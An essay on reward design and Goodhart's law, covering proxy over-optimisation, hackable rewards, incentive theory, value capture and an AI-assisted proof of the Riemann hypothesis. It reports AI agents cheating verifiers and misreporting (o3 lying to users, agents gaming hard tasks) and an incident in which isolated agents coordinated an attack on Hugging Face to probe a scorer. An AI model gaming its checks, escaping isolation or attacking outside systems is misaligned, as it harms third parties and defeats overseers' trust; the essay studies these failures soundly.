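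It is hard to tell how close a model is to such a limit when similar judges also evaluate it. Testing with a different model only partly helps, because models from different companies can have similar preferences. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, both preferred machine-written sections. Even a single judge can give mixed results. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred Motwani and colleagues' trained model in 59% of direct comparisons, but its average rubric score for the stories fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

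The human assessments are therefore the most valuable evidence for rubric training. In all four studies that included them, people preferred the trained model's writing to the starting model's or gave it higher marks, so the rewards captured at least part of what readers care about. However, all four studies concern writing. For medical advice, the evidence comes from AI judges applying doctors' criteria, and neither medical experiment measured whether people understood the answer or did the right thing after reading it.

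## Optimising when only part of the goal is measured

The rubric studies suggest that a reward can be useful even when it captures only part of a goal. How long it stays useful depends on how strongly training optimises it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual warning that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start aiming at it. A case small enough to work out by hand gives some idea of how much optimisation is too much.

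### Three replies and a rare mistake

Suppose a model can give the frightened parent only three replies. The first is vague and does neither good nor harm. The second is calm, lists the warning signs and explains when to go to hospital. The third is soothing and pleasant to read, but tells the parent not to go to hospital whatever happens. The reward is the rating the parent gives that night.

| Reply | Chance before training | Proxy reward | True value |
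|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Soothing but dangerous | 1% | 2 | −2 |

By ordinary standards this is a good proxy. It equals the true value for 99% of the model's replies, and its correlation with the true value is 0.68. A developer who read 50 sample replies would have about a 60% chance of not seeing the dangerous one.

Now the developer trains the model to maximise its average reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model (the usual penalty for drifting). The best policy under that objective has a simple form:

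π ∝ p · exp(r/β)

Here p is a reply's starting probability, r is its reward and π is its new probability after the three replies' weights are scaled to add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation. With β = 1, the calm reply's weight is 0.30 × 2.72, or 0.82, and the dangerous reply's is 0.01 × 7.39, or 0.07. The vague reply's weight stays at 0.69.

| | Vague | Calm | Dangerous | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
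|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| β = 1 | 44% | 52% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.25 | 1% | 35% | 64% | 1.62 | −0.92 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true value peaks at about 0.43, when β is near 0.8, and once β falls below about 0.47 the model is worse than it was before training. Early on, most of the gain comes from turning vague replies into calm ones. Once few vague replies are left, the only way to raise the reward much further is to turn calm replies into dangerous ones. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with their preference models.

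Training changes which answers are common, so a proxy's accuracy on the starting model's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy later. At β = 0.25, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is −0.95.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

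In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot never chooses at random, because gaining a rewarded room always makes up for losing the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of this kind of reward if together they are worth no more than the least valuable thing it includes.

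That reassurance no longer holds if the robot can toss a coin to decide what to do. Suppose it switches from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The two-room reward rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true value falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent may randomise freely, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help. The result depends on averages being weighted sums, because two different weighted sums nearly always rank some pair of mixtures differently, even when they rank all the pure options the same way.

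Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 3. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. But a policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both measures, while a policy that gives the top answer 40% of the time and the bottom answer the other 60% averages 1.2 on the proxy and only 0.8 in true value. So the proxy is hackable, although a model that optimised it fully would always give the best answer.

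This example also shows how strict the definition is. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it is tiny and training is unlikely to come across it. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. They also prove that if an agent has only a finite set of policies, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to it. Language models are closer to the first case, where policies can vary continuously, because they sample words at random and training can shift the probabilities by any amount. However, the theorem for that case covers only finite environments and Markov rewards.

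We need experiments to measure how often reward hacking occurs. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, who built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Skalse and colleagues advise treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

### Rewarding the means

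Some proxies go wrong because they reward steps towards the goal as if they were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell these motives apart will cook her more vegetables, even if she dislikes them and it ought to be looking for healthier ice cream.

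They construct a case in which even a slight confusion of this sort leads to the worst possible result. A holiday is a reasonable illustration, with invented numbers. A day at home is worth 0, a day at the airport −1 and a day at the beach 100. The traveller has to spend about 100 days at home between trips. Travelling whenever possible earns 99 every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day.

Now suppose the reward is learned by observing people's choices. People choose to go to airports, so the learned reward for a day there is 5 instead of −1, an error of 6 points on a scale that runs up to 100. Travelling then earns 105 every 102 days, or 1.03 a day, while staying in the airport earns 5 a day. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in the airport forever, and its true average reward is −1 a day, the lowest any policy could get.

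Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary preference learning could produce such a reward. People who compare short clips tend to favour the one that ends in a promising position. If they compare single steps this way, the standard method learns how promising each position is and uses that as the reward.

The confusion is so harmful here because the agent can't visit the best state often but can stay at the stepping stone indefinitely. The theorem covers only this small example, and the same confusion can be harmless or even useful elsewhere. In Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, the learned reward sometimes worked better than the real one, possibly because it gave credit for promising steps.

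### Paying for what can be measured

Employers had this problem long before AI developers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why so many jobs pay a fixed wage when the employer could reward results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

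In their model, the employer sets a bonus for the measurable task and the worker decides how to divide up effort. If the tests measure basic skills exactly, and the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus per unit of tested effort is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on tested skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on untested ones, and d is the amount of untested effort that each extra unit of tested effort displaces. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and d is 0.8, the bonus should be only 0.2. If effort on untested skills is worth 1.5 instead, the bonus should be −0.2, so the school would do better to discourage drilling. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁. If teachers dislike risk, noisy tests are another reason to keep the bonus small.

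Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. A job done without any care is worth nothing. An hour spent on speed takes the builder the same effort as an hour spent on care, so if there is any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder will spend every hour on speed and the job will be worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the day as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom justify by arguing that people enjoy working up to a point.

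Besides weakening the bonus, employers can restrict what else the worker does, which Holmstrom and Milgrom regard as a substitute for paying for performance. They can also pay by the piece and monitor quality closely, or split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another with a weak one.

### What a contract can mention

A bonus has to depend on something that both sides, and if necessary a court, can confirm. In *What Info Is Verifiable?*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that you can insure yourself against rain tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can confirm only the rain.

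Hanson adds that verifiability seems to be social. People treat a fact as verifiable when they could ask many different sources and get the same confident answer. The sources may agree because each of them looked, or because they all know which answer somebody wants. A dictatorship might insist that its fairness is a checkable fact, and everyone asked would confirm it. Hanson has no theory of how to tell the two kinds of agreement apart, and such a theory would be useful for reward design. For example, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both rated machine-written sections as better than published ones, which could reflect the quality of the writing or a shared preference.

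Contracts leave out a lot, including things a court could confirm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation that might arise. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains that the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which covers every situation. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be.

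Incomplete contracts still work because courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps. A builder whose contract mentions only the deadline still knows not to knock down the neighbour's wall to save a day. If a robot's reward depends only on the finishing date, knocking down the wall does not lower its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to work out how people use this wider context to interpret a contract, and to build AI systems that can do the same. Language models have a head start because their training text covers many of these social norms. It is unclear whether that knowledge still guides a model's behaviour after long training on a narrow reward.

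### Where training differs from employment

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model directly to AI. Their agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several qualities. Training gives each measured quality a weight of λr + (1−λ)w and each unmeasured one only (1−λ)w. Here w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is how far the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

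Suppose accuracy and tact matter equally, only accuracy is measured (with r equal to w), and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of 100 units of effort is 50 each. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 on accuracy and 20 on tact, and loses about 5% of the total value. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99 on accuracy and 1 on tact, and loses about 23%.

"Too little" here means less than the ideal division of the same budget would give, so a model could improve at everything during training and still fall short. The assumption of a fixed budget is also questionable. A teacher's hours are limited, but a tactful reply can be as accurate as a blunt one, and better reading comprehension may improve both tact and accuracy. Wang and Huang accept that the effect is weaker when qualities are related. Qualities seem most likely to compete when length is limited, or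 when tact requires leaving out something that would raise the score.

How far an agent can exploit a score depends on how well the score tracks the goal, especially among the answers that training makes common. Wang and Huang also argue that one overall score makes matters worse because it compresses every quality into a single number, but that doesn't follow. If the number were the true value of the answer, the agent would have nothing to exploit, however many qualities went into it.

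The lesson about weak incentives also has to be adapted to reinforcement learning. Smaller rewards don't weaken the incentive under GRPO, because GRPO rescales them. Developers can weaken the incentive by training for fewer steps, as DeepSeek did when training against its preference model, or by penalising drift from the reference model more heavily. With no incentive at all, the model stays as it was, whereas a builder on a fixed wage will at least listen to what the homeowner wants.

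My biggest worry about training a model on a bad reward is that the effects may be permanent. This is my smallest worry with a builder, because a bad bonus stops mattering when the employer withdraws it.

 A bad reward changes the model itself, and the change can show up later in places where nobody is giving rewards.

### Verifiers are no exception

A verifier's score is exact, but it covers only what the verifier checks. Passing the tests without doing the task gets the same reward of 1 as an honest solution, so under the formula above, training favours both equally over failure. If a model starts out solving a task honestly 30% of the time and cheating 1% of the time, about 97% of its attempts will be honest solutions even after the strongest possible optimisation. If it starts out solving a harder task honestly 0.1% of the time and cheating 1% of the time, the same optimisation leaves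 it cheating in about 91% of its attempts, and on an impossible task only cheating is rewarded.

GRPO strengthens the pattern because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. A cheat among seven failures gets an advantage of +2.65, while the same cheat alongside six honest solutions and one failure gets +0.38, a seventh as much. Cheating should therefore be most common on the hardest tasks and on tasks with setup errors.

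The available evidence fits this. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second-hand summary of METR's findings on AI agents, reports that at least 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and attributes the cheating to the incentives in reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which used two easy tests per problem, is an earlier example.

In 2025, users reported that OpenAI's o3 lied and cheated while working for them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to calling this reward hacking, because a model in everyday use receives no reward. o3 may have learned to cheat because it was rewarded for cheating in training, but the users' reports couldn't establish that. The distinction matters because a better verifier would help only if the original one had rewarded cheating.

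The same caution applies to the largest incident so far, which happened in a test of AI agents' ability to exploit software flaws. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked rather than at stealing answers.

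Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. They also believed the scorer would check whether they had reached the result in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had included no such check, and much of the agents' work went into trying to satisfy it anyway. METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so its finding about motive is a judgement about a very large record, not a measurement.

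Even so, it casts doubt on stricter checking as a solution. An extra check rules out some cheats, but a capable agent can also look for ways to exploit it. An easier improvement would be to accept "this task can't be done" as an answer and reward it when it is true, which gives an agent facing a broken task an honest way to earn reward.

Tools make checking harder as well. Wang and Huang point out that the number of pairs of tools grows much faster than the number of tools, from 45 pairs with 10 tools to 4,950 with 100. If each pair can go wrong in its own way, testing them all soon becomes impractical. A check on the final result covers many of these combinations at once, but it doesn't cover side effects such as the harm to Hugging Face.

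### Gates, caps and limits on drift

The three replies to the parent make it easy to compare several ways designers can get better results from an imperfect reward.

A cap limits how high the reward can go. If the designer sets it at 1, the calm and dangerous replies get the same reward, and the average true value is 0.90 even under the strongest optimisation. A cap of 1.5 only delays the problem, because the dangerous reply still scores highest. The designer therefore has to know roughly what reward separates good answers from suspicious ones. A verifier that marks answers right or wrong has a built-in cap, which is one reason models can be trained so much more against verifiers than against preference models.

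A gate gives no reward unless the answer passes a check, such as containing the hospital instruction. Jin and colleagues' web applications had to work before they could earn marks for quality, and the employer who monitors quality while paying by the piece does much the same. A gate that caught the dangerous reply at random would need to catch it more than half the time to bring that reply's average reward from 2 to below the calm reply's 1. But real gates don't miss at random. A reply that gives the hospital instruction and then talks the parent out of following it will pass every time, and training will make such replies more common.

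β limits drift. This works in this example, but even the best setting gives a true value of only 0.43, while always giving the calm reply would give 1. Finding that setting also requires an independent measure of true value, such as experts who read samples during training. The limit works far better if bad answers start out rare. If the dangerous reply starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, β = 0.25 gives a true value of 0.91 instead of −0.92. Careful training on good examples beforehand may therefore help more than a cleverer reward afterwards.

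The last option is to mix measured and judged signals, and how a designer combines them can matter as much as what they are. Suppose an expert also scores the replies, giving the vague one 0, the calm one 1 and the dangerous one 0.5, because the expert only partly recognises the danger. Adding these to the measured scores gives 0, 2 and 2.5, so the dangerous reply still wins. Taking the lower of each reply's two scores gives 0, 1 and 0.5, so the calm reply wins.

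Combining reward signals made results noisier in *Tulu 3* but helped in some work with rubrics. A second signal helps most when it fails on different answers from the first. OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o failed on the same answers as the thumbs-up ratings, and an AI judge with the same preferences as the model being trained is no better as a second signal.

DeepSeek did not use its preference model on reasoning problems, which in effect followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate the tasks. Nobody can divide the fever reply this way, because the parent reads the medical advice and the reassurance in the same few sentences.

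### Letting users choose among measures

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a more ambitious mixture of reward signals. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the consequences themselves, such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by rating a cake after eating it rather than judging it from the recipe.

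No single measurement would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to fit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. An inner loop thus trains the agent on plentiful measurements, while an outer loop uses a small amount of human feedback to correct the reward.

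Byrnes's reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that choosing among rewards doesn't help if every available choice is bad. Somebody can raise a step count by strapping the counter to a paint shaker, or improve an exam result by bribing the examiner. Blending a hundred such signals gives a hundred-dimensional range of rewards, and Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to find a harmful way of maximising any of them. User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can also get good feedback by pressuring the user.

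Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix such problems today by looking at what the agent does and changing the reward. He expects this to stop working when agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton present their idea as a sketch, and Silver has said in an interview that making it safe needs an enormous amount of research.

The objection is strongest against an agent that can do almost anything to raise its score. Applied to a weaker agent, it would also rule out training on the parent's rating, which improved the replies at β = 1 even though fully maximising that rating would have been disastrous. The outer loop can correct the inner loop only if users notice the harm and report it honestly before the inner loop has gone too far. That is plausible for poor sleep or a failed exam, but much less so for the dangerous fever reply, because most fevers pass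 and a parent whose child was better by morning would probably report being very satisfied.

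## What is lost when a measure replaces a value

The parent's rating on the night of the fever is an inaccurate measure of a reply, and a more accurate measure would fix that. But people also object to perfectly accurate measures, because aiming at a number can change what people are trying to achieve, and better measurement doesn't prevent that.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a long European holiday that a relative took with two old friends, John and Shelley. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Even if the Fitbits counted every step correctly and steps tracked the couple's health exactly, the relative would still have missed their company at the opera.

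### Value capture

Nguyen calls this value capture. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and encounters a simplified version of them, such as a score, in their surroundings, often an institution. Their values are captured when they adopt that version unchanged and it comes to dominate their decisions.

A measure can replace a value even when nobody imposes the measure. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index, and the committee behind the index published a long report explaining how crude the ranking was. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked hard to move up the list, although no reward depended on it. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, Nguyen himself picked up an interest in philosophy's rankings from the way everyone around him talked, became bored with his own writing and nearly left the profession.

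A person can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after a day at a laptop can aim for a step count, check after a few months whether it is helping, and drop it if it isn't. Nguyen says this person is still guided by their fuller idea of health. In a less obvious form of capture, which he calls application capture, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to apply them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count.

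OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update looks a little like application capture. The company presumably still wanted ChatGPT to be helpful, but it relied on users' approval to decide whether the update was helpful. It later promised to look beyond the metrics, which opens them to review again.

Reward hacking does not change the designer's aims, so the designer can notice that something is wrong and object. If the designer has also come to pursue the measure in place of the original value, there may be no one who would object.

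Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) separates the goal of an activity from its purpose. In a passage quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), he writes that catching fish "is the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing". Trying to catch fish makes him look closely at the river, and he starts to notice when different insects hatch and that wild asparagus appears for a week in early spring. The goal is easy to verify, since the fish is either in the net or not. He could get more fish with less trouble from a fishmonger, but he would miss what he notices at the river.

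### Why numbers travel well

Nguyen uses an example from the historian Theodore Porter to explain the practical reason that institutions simplify values. People in England once measured land in hides. Unlike an acre, which is the same size everywhere, a hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil.

Suppose a family needs 60 acres in the valley or 240 on the moor, and a king gives each of his soldiers 120 acres. The soldier in the valley has enough land for two families, and the soldier on the moor has half of what one family needs. If the king instead gives each of them a hide, the amount of land that supports one family, both have enough, but only local people know how big a hide is in each place. An official in London can check acres without knowing anything about the soil. The acre measures area accurately, and it can be used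 anywhere because it leaves out what the land is like.

School grades work in a similar way. A teacher's written comments can tell a future nurse and a future lawyer different things, but an admissions officer can't sort ten thousand sets of comments. In *The Limits of Data*, Nguyen (2024) points out that what is hard to measure tends to drop out of decisions. Planners can easily quantify how much an overpass would speed up traffic, but not how much a wall between two neighbourhoods would harm the community. AI systems trained on such data have the same gaps. For example, algorithms built to raise graduation rates miss whether students became more curious (University of Utah, *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light*, 2026).

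Sociologists use "commensuration" to mean comparing different things by a common metric, which turns differences in kind into differences in amount. American law schools used to have different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby. Then the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank them, mostly by the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whose study Nguyen relies on, found that a school with an unusual mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Most such schools gave up their missions. Before the rankings, students had to think about what they wanted from a legal education in order to choose a school, but afterwards many aimed for the highest-ranked one that would take them.

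The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to a single scale for a different reason. In her view, people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They love a child, respect a colleague and use a hammer. Someone who valued a child only as a useful tool would be making a mistake, and valuing the child more in that same way wouldn't correct it. A score can record how much someone values a thing, but not how they value it. This objection applies even when values can be ranked. A parent may have no trouble ranking her child above her car, but the ranking leaves out most of what the child means to her.

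### Fitting a value to a life

Nguyen's main argument against value capture is that people do better with values they have adjusted to their own circumstances. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He realized from his boredom and dread that this aim didn't suit him, so he began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could. He then came home from climbing trips happy. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes this as learning what to value by trying out a goal and seeing how life goes with it.

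People can't each adjust a shared metric in this way, because their results would no longer be comparable. Individuals can't change how a Fitbit counts steps or how a magazine ranks law schools. Nguyen compares such a metric to a software licence, which users must accept in full or not at all. The argument therefore applies even to people who choose a metric freely, as most Fitbit owners do.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replies that numbers lose context only when somebody pools them across many people, and that detailed data about one person in one situation can keep it. Reward design offers some support, since rubrics written for a single question did better than a general rubric applied to every question. But training still has to compare answers on one scale, and a preference model trained on thousands of people's choices relies on the kind of pooled data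 Nguyen has in mind.

### In defence of measurement

Bias is often invisible without numbers. Suppose the nurses at a busy hospital decide by feel which patients to see first, and patients who speak poor English wait 20 minutes longer on average. Each decision may look reasonable, and only a count across hundreds of patients shows the pattern. The count needs fixed categories, such as "speaks poor English", which will fit some patients badly. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a response in Issues in Science and Technology to Nguyen's essay, accepts much of his argument but adds that some sorting of people into groups is necessary.

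Numbers also let outsiders hold an institution to its promises. Nguyen once helped the humanities departments at his university agree on demands for its administrators. They settled on 5% more faculty positions and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to ask for more creative work, but they left it out because they had no way to track creativity over the years as different people took over the campaign. Without the numerical targets, though, the departments would have had much less to hold the administrators to.

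Judgement without a measure can be arbitrary as well. METR's maintainers turned down patches that their own projects had once merged. The old way of choosing a law school may also look better in hindsight than it was. Applicants with lawyers in the family could ask them about each school's character, but those without may have had little to go on except the prospectus.

Nguyen concedes much of this. He thinks clear shared targets are worth their drawbacks for carbon emissions and vaccination, and much less so for fitness, music or family life. He recommends what he calls value federalism, in which societies set some values at a large scale and leave others to small groups or individuals. He is less hopeful about people who are already captured. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes his answer to whether people can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have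 a great answer here."

It is also hard to know how common capture is. Law students who follow the rankings may be acting sensibly, because employers follow them too. Espeland and Sauder concluded from online discussions that most students cared about the rankings for their own sake, but what people write to fellow applicants is weak evidence of what they value. Adjusting a value to one's own case also isn't always an improvement; for example, a surgeon whose patients do badly might decide that survival rates miss what matters in surgery.

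These replies show that people need measures, but not that anyone has to value them for their own sake. The hospital can count waiting times without its nurses coming to care more about the count than about the patients.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Step counts and rankings are crude measures, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from their inaccuracy. Mathematics is a better test case because a proof checker is as close to a perfect verifier as anyone has built.

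The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million is at most about 550, and similar limits hold however far one counts. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

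On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He started from an older argument that settles a similar question for a simpler system, and Claude did much of the technical work of extending it to whole numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines long, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four things that might have gone wrong.

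| Possible fault | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't really the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in number theory had examined it |
| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib |
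| The checking program has a bug | Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

There is also a proof that two of these checkers can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another checker finished checking the whole proof in under half an hour.

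People need longer to work through the proof. Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary mathematical prose, and he hadn't yet mastered all the mathematics surrounding the argument. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Even at 20 pages a day, a fast pace for such work, reading it would take more than eight years. So for a while hardly anyone could explain why the hypothesis was true, even though everyone could know that it was.

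### The Fields medallists' declaration

Two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

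The medallists explain why the proxy used to work. Nobody could settle a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign that somebody had found some. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument, ideally until a student could follow it in a textbook. A proof supplied by a machine is no longer a reliable sign, because people may not have learned anything from it yet. This part of the declaration is a complaint about the accuracy of what people infer from a proof, not the accuracy of the checking.

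Another part is closer to Nguyen's worry. The medallists fear that people will forget what the proofs were for, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". They mention students, whose supervisors often choose a problem for the skills it will develop. A student who gets the answer from a machine reaches the goal but misses the purpose, which was to develop those skills.

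Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but refused to sign the declaration. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) objects to the suggestion that there is one right reason to do mathematics. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, others the reverse, and many are somewhere in between. Gowers thinks the declaration seems to imply that a large number of mathematicians, including him, have the wrong temperament. He has had early access to OpenAI's models and says the company has never paid him.

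He still accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the gaps between them, getting 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking the gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a row in which every number is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This didn't prove the theorem, so a verifier would have given him 0, but when he later studied the subject at school he understood it far better than he otherwise would have.

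Gowers's research group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove theorems without that insight, so the group has lost one of its main reasons for the work. Gowers thinks that understanding how people find proofs is still worth pursuing.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has kept changing, from geometric constructions to algebra and then to proofs that rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. He compares the loss of famous problems to the loss of longitude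 as a great scientific challenge, which nobody mourns now that sailors can find their position by satellite.

The comparison works for people who wanted the answer, such as sailors who wanted to know their position, or the mathematicians who proved those hundreds of conditional results and wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. It works less well for people who valued what the search would teach them. His point about undigested theorems is also limited, because many people each understand part of the classification, whereas on 20 November it wasn't clear that anyone understood much.

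In the other response on that site, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, finds the declaration naive because companies have commercial aims and there was never any reason to expect them to share those of mathematicians. By Nguyen's definition, the companies aren't captured, since they never held the richer value, but mathematicians might be. Doğan points out that departments already count papers and citations and judge young researchers by their publication lists, so mathematicians had begun to reward output long before AI became good at producing it.

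### What a correct reward leaves open

"Prove the Riemann hypothesis" has about as good a reward function as any goal could have. The reward is 1 if the checkers accept a proof of that exact statement and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians could accept the verdict and still disagree about how much the proof achieved, and that disagreement couldn't be due to a badly written reward.

The checker also gives every valid proof the same reward, whatever the theorem. A proof that 7,919 × 6,841 = 54,173,879 earns a reward of 1, and so would a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody has to decide that the Riemann hypothesis is worth years of effort, and that decision depends on what they think mathematics is for.

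A designer could try to reward understanding directly. They could reward shorter proofs, but short proofs can be baffling. Rewarding explanations that help students solve new problems seems much better, but someone would have to choose the problems, and students can be drilled for a test without understanding the material. If Timothy Nguyen is right that standards of understanding change, a reward fixed in 2026 would also go out of date.

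So far people have still looked for the reasons behind the bare verdict. Lean's community wrote that it looked forward to work explaining the new ideas. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. A day later Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation based on one simplification and one exposition by others. It leaves one necessary estimate unproved, so it can't yet fully replace the Lean code. This is encouraging, but the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and hundreds of lesser theorems proved by machine may never attract anyone willing to explain them.

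### Would the parent miss anything?

Helpfulness has no verifier of this quality, but suppose the scoring worked, and two assistants would give the same reply to every possible message. Developers trained one on a score, and the other learned another way, perhaps from years of working alongside good nurses. The parent gets the same advice from either, so it isn't obvious what she could have lost if hers was trained on the score.

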